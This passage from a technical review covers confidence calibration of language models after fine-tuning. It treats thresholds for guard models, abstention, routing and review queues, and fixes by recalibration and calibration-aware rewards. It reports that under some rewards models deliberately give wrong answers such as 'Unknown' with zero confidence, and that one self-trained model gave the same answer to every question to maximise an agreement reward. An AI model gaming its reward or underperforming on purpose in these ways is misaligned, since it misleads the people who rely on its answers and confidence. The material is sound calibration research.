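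Operators can also miss errors because they lack labels. *GLiDE* (2026), which presents a fast decision model, defines two quantities for a program that accepts answers with confidence of at least τ:

share accepted = answers with confidence ≥ τ / all answers,

selective risk = wrong answers with confidence ≥ τ / answers with confidence ≥ τ.

A program can calculate the share of answers accepted, but calculating the selective risk requires someone to check accepted answers, which automatic acceptance was meant to avoid.

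### A worked example

Suppose a guard model scores 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless messages and 3 for harmful ones. Messages that score at least 2 go to a reviewer. A new version of the model lowers or raises every score by 0.5, and the operator keeps the threshold at 2.

| Scores | Messages flagged | Harmful messages missed | Share of flagged messages that are harmful |
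|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,090 | 159 | 27% |
| All lower by 0.5 | 1,310 | 309 | 53% |
| All higher by 0.5 | 7,550 | 67 | 12% |

The AUROC is 0.98 in all three cases, so a benchmark that measures only ranking would show no change. When scores fall, the number of missed harmful messages almost doubles. But the queue shrinks by more than half, and a larger share of the messages in it are harmful, so reviewers may well think the guard has improved.

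The meaning of the threshold has also changed. Originally, 4.3% of messages scoring exactly at the threshold of 2 were harmful. That share becomes 17% after scores fall and 1% after they rise. If the original threshold minimized total cost, a missed harmful message must cost about 23 times as much as a review. With that ratio, the fall raises total cost by 25% and the rise raises it by 35%. The extra cost of the rise shows up immediately in reviewers' hours, while the extra cost of the fall comes from harm that nobody has found.

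*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, proposes measuring the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions. In the example, this share is 1.8% when scores fall and 4.5% when they rise. The 1.8% consists of about 1,790 messages that no longer get a review, 150 of which are harmful. Even a small share can reflect a serious change, so someone has to inspect the affected cases.

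### Absolute and quantile cut-offs

A threshold at a fixed value, such as 2, is an *absolute* cut-off. A *quantile* cut-off selects a fixed share, such as the 3% of messages with the highest scores. In the example, the top 3% contains 837 of the 1,000 harmful messages. Adding 0.5 to every score or subtracting 0.5 from every score doesn't change which messages are in the top 3%, and neither does any other change that keeps the messages in the same order.

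A quantile cut-off misses a larger share of harmful messages than an absolute one when harm becomes more common. Suppose the number of harmful messages among the 100,000 rises to 3,000 and the score distributions stay as they were. The absolute cut-off now flags 4,730 messages and still misses 16% of the harmful ones. The quantile cut-off flags 3,000 as before and misses 27%.

Neither method works if every message gets the same score. An absolute cut-off then flags all the messages or none, and reviewing 3% of them amounts to picking at random, which would catch about 30 of the original 1,000 harmful ones.

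Reordering also changes which items a quantile cut-off selects. For the judges Zhang and Yang studied, turnover in the top 30% was higher between versions than between repeated runs of one version. The difference was 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

A program that handles messages one at a time can't rank the whole day's messages before acting on each one, so it estimates the top-3% cut-off from earlier scores. If those scores came from the previous version of the model, the quantile cut-off is as out of date as an absolute one until the program recalculates it from the new version's scores.

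### Using scores only for ranking

If the values are so unstable, perhaps people should use scores only to rank items. This works well when the number of items to select is fixed in advance. A team that can review 3,000 messages a day should review the 3,000 with the highest scores, whatever those scores mean. Ranking also suits reward-model scores for responses to the same prompt, because those scores have an arbitrary zero point.

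For other decisions, a ranking contains too little information. A program that blocks the highest-scoring 3% of messages will block 3,000 of 100,000 even on a day when none are harmful. Using a fixed quota avoids assuming that scores have kept their meaning, but it assumes that harm or error is as common as before. A program that decides whether to pay an invoice needs an estimate of how likely the extracted total is to be right, which the invoice's rank among others doesn't provide.

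Rankings can also change with a new version. Zhang and Yang conclude that a pipeline based on ranks can skip recalibration while it keeps the same judge, but has to check the ranking when it replaces the judge. In their comparison, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed at the decision boundary on 33% of proposals. Converting the scores with an increasing function reduced this to 19%. Ranking would probably have avoided much of the disagreement that the conversion removed, but not the disagreement that remained.

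The most confident answers can become less accurate even when AUROC barely changes. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own answers for five rounds and tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions. AUROC went from 0.711 to 0.704, a difference that chance could explain. But accuracy among the most confident fifth of answers fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. That fifth contains only 120 answers, so a program that accepted only those would have made 24 errors instead of 16. A measure that gives more weight to the top of the confidence ranking also fell, by more than chance would explain, in all three training runs.

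### Stale thresholds for abstention

The loss of coverage that Shihab and colleagues found is still the most direct measurement of what happens when an old threshold is kept after fine-tuning. Research on abstention mostly tests what happens when the questions change rather than the model.

A threshold can transfer well to new questions when the model and the kind of question stay the same. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) chose abstention thresholds on one half of a test set and applied them to the other half. The abstention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. The test did not measure whether the models abstained on the right questions.

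Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested what happens with a different set of questions, using 12 open models from four families, with three training stages from each. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, so answering gave a higher expected score only when the probability of being right was above t. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct and used labelled TriviaQA questions to convert the result into a probability. Moon then applied a threshold of 0.75 to PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects ranging from obscure to popular.

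The models answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored lower on average than if they had answered none, so fewer than 75% of their answers must have been right. When Moon fitted the conversion on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the threshold made the models abstain too often instead.

Moon also found a shift like the one in the worked example. From supervised fine-tuning to preference tuning, the gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions grew by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. After a correction for overall confidence, AUROC differed by at most 0.016 between the stages. A threshold chosen after the first stage would probably accept more answers after the second, though Moon did not test this.

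Putting the threshold in the prompt does not solve the problem. At a stated threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 91% of questions when told to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", compared with 20% without that instruction. Raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 then lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should never lower abstention. Moon also trained one model to follow stated thresholds. At 0.75, that model answered 1% of questions, but it answered more than 90% when the prompt also asked for a short reply.

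### Routing and requests for help

A router sends each question to one of several models, often using a threshold on confidence or difficulty. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, lists outdated routers as a common type of failure. Routers become outdated as operators add, remove and update the models behind them. Some newer routers can handle new models without being retrained.

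Sending too many questions to the expensive model can be as hard to notice as sending too few. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that the answers remain good, so the problem shows up only in costs or traffic.

Few experiments measure what happens when an operator changes a model but keeps the old threshold. *Route, Communicate, and Reason* (2026) comes close. It describes a system in which several models exchange messages and fitted thresholds control the routing. Replacing one model makes those thresholds invalid. Without the step that adjusts for the new model, accuracy dropped 18 percentage points and took more than 20 queries to recover. The thresholds apply to numerical representations of the messages, so the result may not carry over to confidence scores.

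*When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) uses an uncertainty threshold to help decide when a model should reason step by step. The thresholds that worked ranged from 10 to 39 across different models, though three of the models shared the value 32.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had five models rate how incomplete a user's request was from 0 to 1, and ask for clarification if the rating reached a threshold. On simulated household tasks with a threshold of 0.75, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on about 4% of the incomplete requests and DeepSeek-v3.2 on about 98%. With a threshold of 0.5, the figures were 48% and 93%. The instructions said that 0.5 meant at least one detail was missing and 1 meant critical details were missing, so GPT-5.1 may have rated most incomplete requests at 0.5.

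DeepSeek asked about more of the incomplete requests at the higher threshold, which would be impossible if its ratings had stayed the same. Either its ratings vary between runs or they depend on the threshold in its instructions. The comparison is between models from different companies, so it shows how badly a threshold can transfer but not how much one round of fine-tuning changes its effect.

### Human review

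Published measurements of human review queues before and after a model update are hard to find. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar situation. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the text. They then added random noise to the embeddings to imitate an update, without changing the classifier.

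The classifier's AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.5, which is no better than chance. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the paper reports that 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. A program that sent only low-confidence cases to people would have missed most of the errors.

The simulated update was probably much larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues describe noise with σ = 0.02 as a change of about one degree in the direction of the embedding. But their formula applies this noise separately to each of about 900 dimensions, so its total length is about 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding. Noise of that length changes the direction by about 30 degrees. They did not test embeddings from a model before and after real fine-tuning.

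A real round of training can have much less effect. Sahoo warns that even slight overconfidence matters when a threshold decides what people review. But in the experiment with sycophantic rewards, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin rose only from 0.199 to 0.223. With about 90 answers per bin, chance could easily explain that difference.

### When scores select the next round's training data

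A threshold that selects training data also affects the next version of the model. In the worked example, suppose people label the flagged messages, and the operator treats all the others as harmless and trains the next guard on both. After scores fall by 0.5, about 1,790 messages that people would previously have reviewed enter the training data labelled harmless, although about 8% of them are harmful. Training with log loss pushes the guard's scores toward those labels, so the next version will tend to score similar messages even lower, and fewer will reach a reviewer. Having people label a random sample of unflagged messages would provide evidence against the false labels.

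Confidence can reinforce itself in a similar way when a model labels its own training data. Training on a wrong label makes the model more likely to repeat the error, which researchers call *confirmation bias*. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) explains that developers reduce this bias by using confidence filters to exclude unreliable labels. Some filters use a fixed threshold, and others adjust it for each class or as training proceeds. Such a filter helps only while confident labels are right more often than less confident ones.

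Training on a model's own answers does not have to make it more confident. If the answers are exact samples from the model's distribution p, the average gradient of the log probability is

Σ p(y)·∇log p(y) = ∇Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0,

so the expected update is zero. In the five-round experiment by Sumit and colleagues, confidence nevertheless rose by 4.9 percentage points relative to accuracy. They traced this to training twice on each answer and to a sampling method that left out unlikely words. When they removed both, the variety of the model's answers stayed constant, though they ran this test only once.

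Keeping only confident answers also breaks the condition for a zero average update, because the remaining answers are no longer a fair sample. Sumit and colleagues tested this by training on the more confident half of the answers in each round. Confidence rose by 4.6 points relative to accuracy, but fell by 0.3 points when they kept a random half. The confident-half result comes from a single run, and random-half results typically varied by about 2 points between runs, so the evidence is only suggestive.

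The filter used a quantile cut-off that always kept half the answers, and this didn't prevent overconfidence. With an absolute cut-off, rising confidence would let more answers through each round, until the filter removed almost nothing.

This drift had little practical effect when the model trained on all its answers. Sumit and colleagues had fitted a correction to the original model's confidence. After five rounds, the old correction gave an ECE of 0.090, and a newly fitted one gave 0.089. The old correction did much worse when half the training answers came from a reference set, which is a common way to keep self-training from degrading a model. Confidence then fell 19 points below accuracy, and the ECE was 0.192, so a fixed threshold would have sent many correct answers to review.

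Training directly on agreement can have more extreme results. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model earned a reward when its answer matched the majority of its own answers to the same question. After extended training, the reward jumped while accuracy on new questions collapsed, because the model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every question. A program that accepted an answer whenever the model's samples agreed would have accepted almost every answer.

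Filters based on outside data can also be biased. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) found that selecting generated examples by their similarity to a small set of real data removed rare but valid examples, and that repeated rounds made this worse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studied imperfect filters mathematically, using linear regression. According to Sumit and colleagues, it found that early improvements level off or reverse unless the filter is perfectly reliable.

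A confidence filter sometimes discards useful data. *StreamHear* (2026) used one speech-recognition model to transcribe recordings and trained another on the transcripts. On one test set, the second model had a word error rate of 6.92% when trained on only the highest-confidence quarter of the transcripts and 6.63% when trained on all of them. Error rates fell steadily on both datasets as the researchers kept more transcripts. The first model had already adapted to this kind of recording, so even its lower-confidence transcripts were probably good enough to learn from.

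## Restoring the meaning of scores by recalibration and training

When a new model version changes what its scores mean, a developer can fit a correction to the scores without changing the model. A developer who controls the training can also adjust the training so that the model produces better scores.

### Fitting a map from scores to probabilities

To recalibrate the new model's scores, the developer fits a function h to items that the model has scored and whose outcomes are known. This function then converts every later score into a probability. Three kinds of function are common.

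*Temperature scaling* divides the model's logits ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … by one number, T, before turning them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(ℓ_i/T) / Σ exp(ℓ_j/T).

A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled items. With two possible answers, applying T is the same as dividing the log odds by T.

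*Platt scaling*, which John Platt proposed in 1999, fits a logistic curve with two parameters:

h(s) = σ(a·s + b).

The constant b lets Platt scaling raise or lower all the probabilities together. It works on any numerical score, so it can convert one version's reward-model scores into, for example, the probability that a user is satisfied.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It finds the non-decreasing function h that minimises

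Σ (z_i − h(s_i))²,

where z_i is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answers scored 0.7 are right 70% of the time and an equal number scored 0.8 are right 60% of the time, it gives both groups 0.65.

A few hundred labelled answers are usually enough to fit a temperature or a Platt curve. Isotonic regression can fit any increasing curve, so it overfits more easily. A common rule of thumb is to use at least a thousand answers for it. A developer with a high threshold needs many labelled answers with scores near it. If 95% of 200 answers scored around 0.95 are right, the standard error of that percentage is 1.5 percentage points. Reducing it to half a point takes about 1,900 answers.

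### A worked temperature correction

In the earlier example of reward training with β = 0.4, the model learned to give a probability of 0.95 to answers that were right 80% of the time. Suppose a developer labels equal numbers of answers from four groups, which are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The temperature that gives the lowest log loss on these answers is T = 2.03.

| Share right | Confidence after training | Log odds | Log odds divided by 2.03 | Corrected confidence |
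|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 0.70 | 0.86 | 1.85 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 2.89 | 1.42 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 4.20 | 2.07 | 0.89 |

The correction lowers the ECE from 0.127 to 0.010. A program with a threshold of 0.95 now sends all four groups to review, as it should. A single temperature works well here because the training roughly doubled the log odds in every group.

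The correction also depends on how precisely the program stores its scores. With β = 0.1, the same training gives the last two groups probabilities of 0.9994 and 0.99996. Temperature scaling can still separate them, but if the program rounds scores to two decimal places, both become 1.00 and no correction can recover the difference.

### Correcting risk scores

A guard model's scores overstate the risk when harmful messages are rarer in the traffic than in the calibration data. The operator can correct the scores with Bayes' rule, as described earlier, using only an estimate of the share of harmful messages in the traffic. A labelled random sample can provide this estimate. If the share is 2%, a sample of 1,000 messages contains about 20 harmful ones, so the estimate will be rough.

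The labels also have to follow the current content policy. If the operator used to allow ambiguous messages and now counts them as harmful, a map fitted to the old labels estimates the probability that a message is harmful under the old policy. Refitting the map on new labels helps if the guard already gives ambiguous messages higher scores than harmless ones. Otherwise, the guard needs more training.

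When annotators reasonably disagree about whether a message is harmful, the training target can be the fraction who call it harmful. If three of five do, the target is 0.6, and log loss is lowest when the guard's score is also 0.6. The score then estimates how likely an annotator is to call the message harmful, which may differ from how likely the message is to cause harm.

### Calibration replay

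Prediction sets need a valid cut-off rather than a probability for each answer. After measuring how much coverage falls when a model goes through successive rounds of fine-tuning, Shihab and colleagues proposed *calibration replay*, which refits the cut-off after every round:

1. For each task, set aside 200 labelled examples and never train on them.
2. Fine-tune the model on the next task.
3. Use the new model to compute −log p for the right answer to every stored example, including those from earlier tasks.
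4. For each task, sort the 200 values. For a target of 90%, take the value at position 0.9 × 201 = 180.9, rounded up, which is the 181st smallest.
5. Use that value as the task's cut-off until the next round.

The new model scores both the stored examples and the new questions, so the rank argument applies again and coverage is 181/201, just over 90%.

In the earlier example, fine-tuning lowered the second answer's probability to 0.08, so the old cut-off of 2.3 excluded it. If the refitted cut-off is 3.0, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.05. The set then contains the second answer again, and the question goes to a person as it did before.

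Shihab and colleagues compared several corrections on Llama-3 8B after a mixed sequence of tasks:

| Correction | Coverage loss (points) |
|---|---|
| None, old thresholds | 33.1 |
| One threshold, fitted on the latest task | 12.8 |
| A temperature for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold, fitted on all tasks pooled | 5.6 |
| Calibration replay, 200 examples per task | 1.8 |
| New thresholds from 1,000 fresh examples per task | 1.1 |

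Temperature scaling probably does worse than replay because it minimizes log loss over all the scores, while coverage depends on the scores near one cut-off.

A pooled threshold guarantees 90% coverage only on average over the tasks. If right answers tend to have high probabilities on one task and low ones on another, the same threshold might cover 98% of the right answers on the first task and 82% on the second. The average is still 90%, but users of the second task get a miss rate of 18% instead of the promised 10%. The paper proves that a task's coverage can fall short by at most the total variation distance between that task and the mixture of all tasks, which can be large when the tasks are very different.

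The guarantee for replay also holds only on average over the possible choices of 200 examples. The coverage of any one cut-off is typically about two points above or below 90%. These differences should cancel on average, so the published loss of 1.8 points probably counts deviations in both directions. It is close to the average deviation of 1.7 points expected with 200 examples. The pooled result also suggests that the loss counts both directions, because gains and losses would otherwise cancel between tasks. The loss was 4.8 points with 50 examples per task and 0.6 with 1,000.

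Replay worked about as well elsewhere. It cut the average loss across five models and seven sequences from 20.6 points to about 1.5. It also brought the loss to within two points when the researchers combined it with each of ten methods for preventing forgetting.

Some of the paper's other claims are weaker. According to the abstract, replay uses less than 1% of the memory of ordinary experience replay, based on a comparison of 1,600 stored examples with about 100,000. But each task had 10,000 training examples, so replaying 1% of the examples from eight tasks would take only 800. The tables are also inconsistent, since one lists an accuracy loss of 1.9 points for replay on the mixed sequence and another lists 8. Replay doesn't change the model's answers, so the loss should match the 8.3 points of ordinary fine-tuning, unless the first table combines replay with another method.

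Replay restores coverage by including more answers in each set where necessary. Without the sizes of the sets, we cannot tell how many more questions would go to human review. To use replay, the program must also be able to identify which task each question belongs to. The stored examples have to resemble the questions that now arrive, because refitting on old questions corrects for changes in the model but not in what users ask.

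### What a map cannot repair

All of these maps keep the order of the scores or merge neighbouring scores into ties, so they can undo a shift but not a reordering or a collapse. With more than two options, though, temperature scaling can slightly change the order of questions, because it depends on all the logits.

If fine-tuning changes how a model's scores rank its answers, a recalibration map can still make the new scores calibrated. If answers scored 0.95 are right 80% of the time, the map changes 0.95 to 0.80, whichever answers they are. But it does not restore the old ranking. If the new ranking is worse, fewer answers will reach a corrected confidence of 0.95, and the program will need more human review to keep the same error rate. If higher confidence goes with lower accuracy, as it did for three of the models that matched texts to their writers, isotonic regression can at best give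 every answer nearly the same probability.

If a judge's scores have collapsed so that 93% of proposals get the same rating, recalibration will give those proposals the same corrected rating, because h(s) has one value for each s. To distinguish them, the developer has to obtain a different score, for example by asking for a percentile or a list of defects instead of a grade.

A map can also be right on average but wrong for particular groups of questions. Suppose answers scored 0.95 are correct 99% of the time for history questions and 81% of the time for law questions, with equal numbers of each. The map then converts 0.95 to 0.90 for both subjects. The developer can fit a separate map for each subject, but each map needs its own labels.

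A separate classifier can sometimes correct scores that a recalibration map cannot, because it processes the question and answer again and can rank the answers differently. But the developer has to train a second model and run it on every answer.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can instead train the model to state a better confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and then a confidence c between 0 and 1. With z = 1 for a right answer and z = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

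R = z − (c − z)².

The first term rewards correctness, and the second is the Brier penalty. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)².

The last form shows that the expected reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the model states the true probability, an answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49, and one with a 30% chance has an expected reward of 0.09.

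The correctness term is needed because the Brier penalty alone would reward the model for giving wrong answers on purpose. An answer with a 70% chance of being right, given with 70% confidence, receives −0.21 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, receives 0.

Damani and colleagues started with the pre-trained model Qwen2.5-7B and trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions could not be answered reliably. They compared RLCR with training on correctness alone, and with training a separate 7-billion-parameter model afterwards to predict which answers were right. The new-question columns are averages over six other datasets.

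| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, new questions | ECE, new questions | AUROC, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

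After training on correctness alone, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37, the same as its error rate, so it must have stated close to 100% confidence in nearly every answer. A recalibration map could reduce the ECE to almost zero by changing 1.00 to 0.63, but this would not separate any right answers from wrong ones. Training with RLCR produced confidence that separated them to some extent, but it lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

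When the researchers trained on mathematics problems instead, RLCR's accuracy was again almost the same as with the correctness reward, at 72.7% against 72.9%. RLCR and the classifier both had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier was better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR doesn't always beat a classifier on the kind of question used for training, but it had a higher AUROC on new questions in both experiments.

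An ECE of 0.21 on new questions is still large, so a developer who trains with RLCR would have to label some answers from the intended use and fit a recalibration map before relying on a confidence threshold.

RLCR also makes responses longer, because the model analyses its uncertainty before stating its confidence. On HotpotQA, responses averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 after training on correctness alone. Leaving out the analysis reduced the average to 113 tokens and raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-trained model to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

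### Rewards that encourage wrong answers

Small changes to such a reward can make deliberate errors profitable. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. For honesty to pay, f must rise with c, g must fall, and

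c·f′(c) + (1 − c)·g′(c) = 0.

If the model states its true chance p of being right, its expected reward is p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p). Because of the condition above, this changes at the rate f(p) − g(p) as p increases. A better chance of being right therefore never lowers the expected reward if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when both are given with almost no confidence.

RLCR passes this test because right and wrong answers both earn 0 when the model reports zero confidence. Doubling the Brier penalty fails it because the right answer then earns −1 while the wrong one still earns 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being right and the model reports that confidence honestly, its expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. The model can then earn more by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Adding a log-loss penalty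 to the correctness reward creates the same incentive for any p below about 0.65.

Tan and colleagues tested this with three small models, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. These are accuracies for Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs missing from each question:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
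| Correctness and Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log-loss penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. The same reward reduced accuracy to nearly zero on one set of mathematics problems but did no visible harm on another, so a developer could test an unsafe reward on one dataset and see nothing wrong.

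A safe reward does not guarantee good training either. One reward that passes the test gives c for a right answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one. On a set of advanced mathematics problems, it reduced accuracy on the easy questions from 53% to 33%. The proof describes where the reward is highest, but training may not reach that point.

However, this reward penalises overconfidence more than an equal amount of underconfidence, so a model that misses the optimum tends to be less overconfident. Other rewards penalise underconfidence more. All these rewards are highest when the model reports the true probability, so the choice between them matters only because real training falls short of that optimum. A reward that leans towards underconfidence makes more sense for automatic acceptance, where a mistake is usually far worse than an unnecessary review.

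### Separating the answer from the confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward makes them interfere with each other. Their proof, discussed earlier, does not show that this conflict is unavoidable, but interference is plausible in practice. Under RLCR, a correct answer with a poorly chosen confidence receives a lower reward, so the update does less to reinforce the reasoning that produced the answer.

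Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), gives the two parts of a response separate rewards. The reward for correctness changes only the probabilities of the tokens in the reasoning and answer. The confidence tokens have their own reward, −|c − t|, with the target

t = λ·(share of the group that is right) + (1 − λ)·z.

The group consists of several responses to the same question, so the group's accuracy is an estimate of how hard the question is for the model. The term z lets the model state more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. DCPO needs no labels beyond the answer checks that ordinary GRPO already uses.

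Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on five sets of competition mathematics problems. The expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence was 0.128 after DCPO, 0.139 after RLCR and 0.372 after ordinary GRPO. Accuracy was 60.8% for DCPO and 56.5% for RLCR. When they combined the rewards instead of separating them, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258.

The case against RLCR is less clear than these averages suggest. GRPO's accuracy was 60.4% when the model only answered, but 57.4% when it also stated a confidence, as the RLCR model did. RLCR was 0.9 points less accurate than the second figure, the same loss as in Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment. RLCR was more accurate than GRPO on three of the five sets, but 7 and 4 points less accurate on the two hardest, AIME 2024 and 2025, which have only 30 problems each. However, RLCR was also less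 accurate on a larger set of programming problems, scoring 26.7%, compared with 32.0% for GRPO and 31.4% for DCPO.

DCPO has a theoretical weakness of its own, because the absolute difference |c − t| is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose λ is 0.5 and 70% of the responses to a question are right. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that cannot tell which of its answers are right does best by stating the median target, 0.85, although its chance of being right is 0.70. Ma and colleagues' proof that DCPO leads to calibrated confidence assumes a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they used. The measured calibration was still good, perhaps because the model got many of the test questions nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

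How well confidence can be corrected after training depends heavily on the classifier's input. Ma and colleagues also conclude that such correction is insufficient, because their classifier reached an ECE of 0.271 and an AUROC of only 0.575, but it was a small network given only statistics about token probabilities. The classifier in the RLCR experiments, a full language model given the solution, did much better on mathematics.

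### Training the ranking

If a recalibration map can fix the level of the scores but not their order, it makes sense to train for a good order. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) introduced calibration-aware policy optimisation (CAPO), which does this for answer probabilities. CAPO measures confidence as the average log probability per token over the whole response. For a right and a wrong response to the same question, let d be the confidence of the right one minus that of the wrong one.

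The paper shows that GRPO, without its division by the standard deviation, in effect pushes d up equally for every such pair, including pairs already in the right order. CAPO minimises log(1 + exp(−d/τ)), which weights each pair by σ(−d/τ). With τ = 0.5, a pair with d = −1 gets a weight of 0.88 and a pair with d = 1 gets 0.12, so training concentrates on pairs in which the wrong response has the higher confidence. CAPO also excludes right responses that had a very low probability under the original model, which may be lucky guesses, and wrong responses that had a very high probability, which may contain only a small slip.

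On AIME 2025, a model with 7 billion parameters had an AUROC within questions of 0.79 when trained with CAPO and 0.54 with GRPO. For a model with 1.5 billion, the figures were 0.78 and 0.63. CAPO's accuracy on the test sets was generally similar to GRPO's or better. When Wang and colleagues used confidence to choose among several responses, accuracy on the two AIME sets rose by 5 points, or about three of the 60 problems.

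CAPO's loss compares only responses to the same question, which suits a program that picks the best of several responses. A program that decides which questions to send to a person needs to compare confidence across questions, which the loss does not directly train. The results are still encouraging for this second use, since CAPO had the best accuracy among answered questions over most thresholds. Because CAPO does not produce probabilities of being right, the developer would still need to choose the threshold, or fit a Platt curve, on labelled answers.

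### Confidence values that the model rarely states

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that this limits every method that rewards stated confidence. They sampled ten responses per question from three models before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong.

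Their analysis shows that the push towards a confidence value is proportional to the probability that the model already gives it:

push towards c_i = π_i·(u_i − average u),

where π_i is the probability of stating c_i and u_i is the expected reward for doing so. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model can state either 95% or 30%. If it states 30% once in 1,000 responses, the push towards 30% is 0.0004. If it states 30% a quarter of the time, the push is 0.08, almost 200 times as large. In the first case, a group of eight responses contains the better value less than 1% of the time, so most groups teach the model nothing about it.

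After Qwen3-8B was trained with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. The model kept using a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Other results suggest the limit is a matter of degree. When Ma and colleagues trained the same model with its long reasoning mode switched off, RLCR raised the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.609 to 0.753. They too found that the confidence clustered at extreme values. Damani and colleagues started from a model that had only been pre-trained, and AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.69 on HotpotQA. That model may have used a wider range of confidence values from the start.

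The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model generates 50 responses to each question. Each response's target confidence is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training data contain equal numbers of responses for each target value, so the model is also trained to state low and middling confidence. All the responses are used to train the confidence, but only the right ones are used to train the reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to repeat mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR and DCPO, with similar accuracy.

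If an earlier round of training has narrowed the range of confidence that a model states, a calibration reward in the next round can reinforce fewer levels of confidence. A developer who adds such a reward late may first have to widen the range with supervised examples.

### Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning can also come last. Xie and colleagues applied it to a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and it greatly improved the model's calibration.

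The new examples can also change how the model reasons. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the original GSM8K solutions, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. With *self-distillation*, in which the model writes its own solutions and trains on the correct ones, accuracy rose to 94.6%.

Keeping only correct solutions for training can sharpen answer probabilities, as the STaR example showed. But the confidence on these problems came from separately asking the model whether its answer was correct, and the training data included examples of that task too. The model could therefore keep its own style of reasoning while learning to judge correctness better. A developer who used the solution's probability as the confidence might not see the same benefit.

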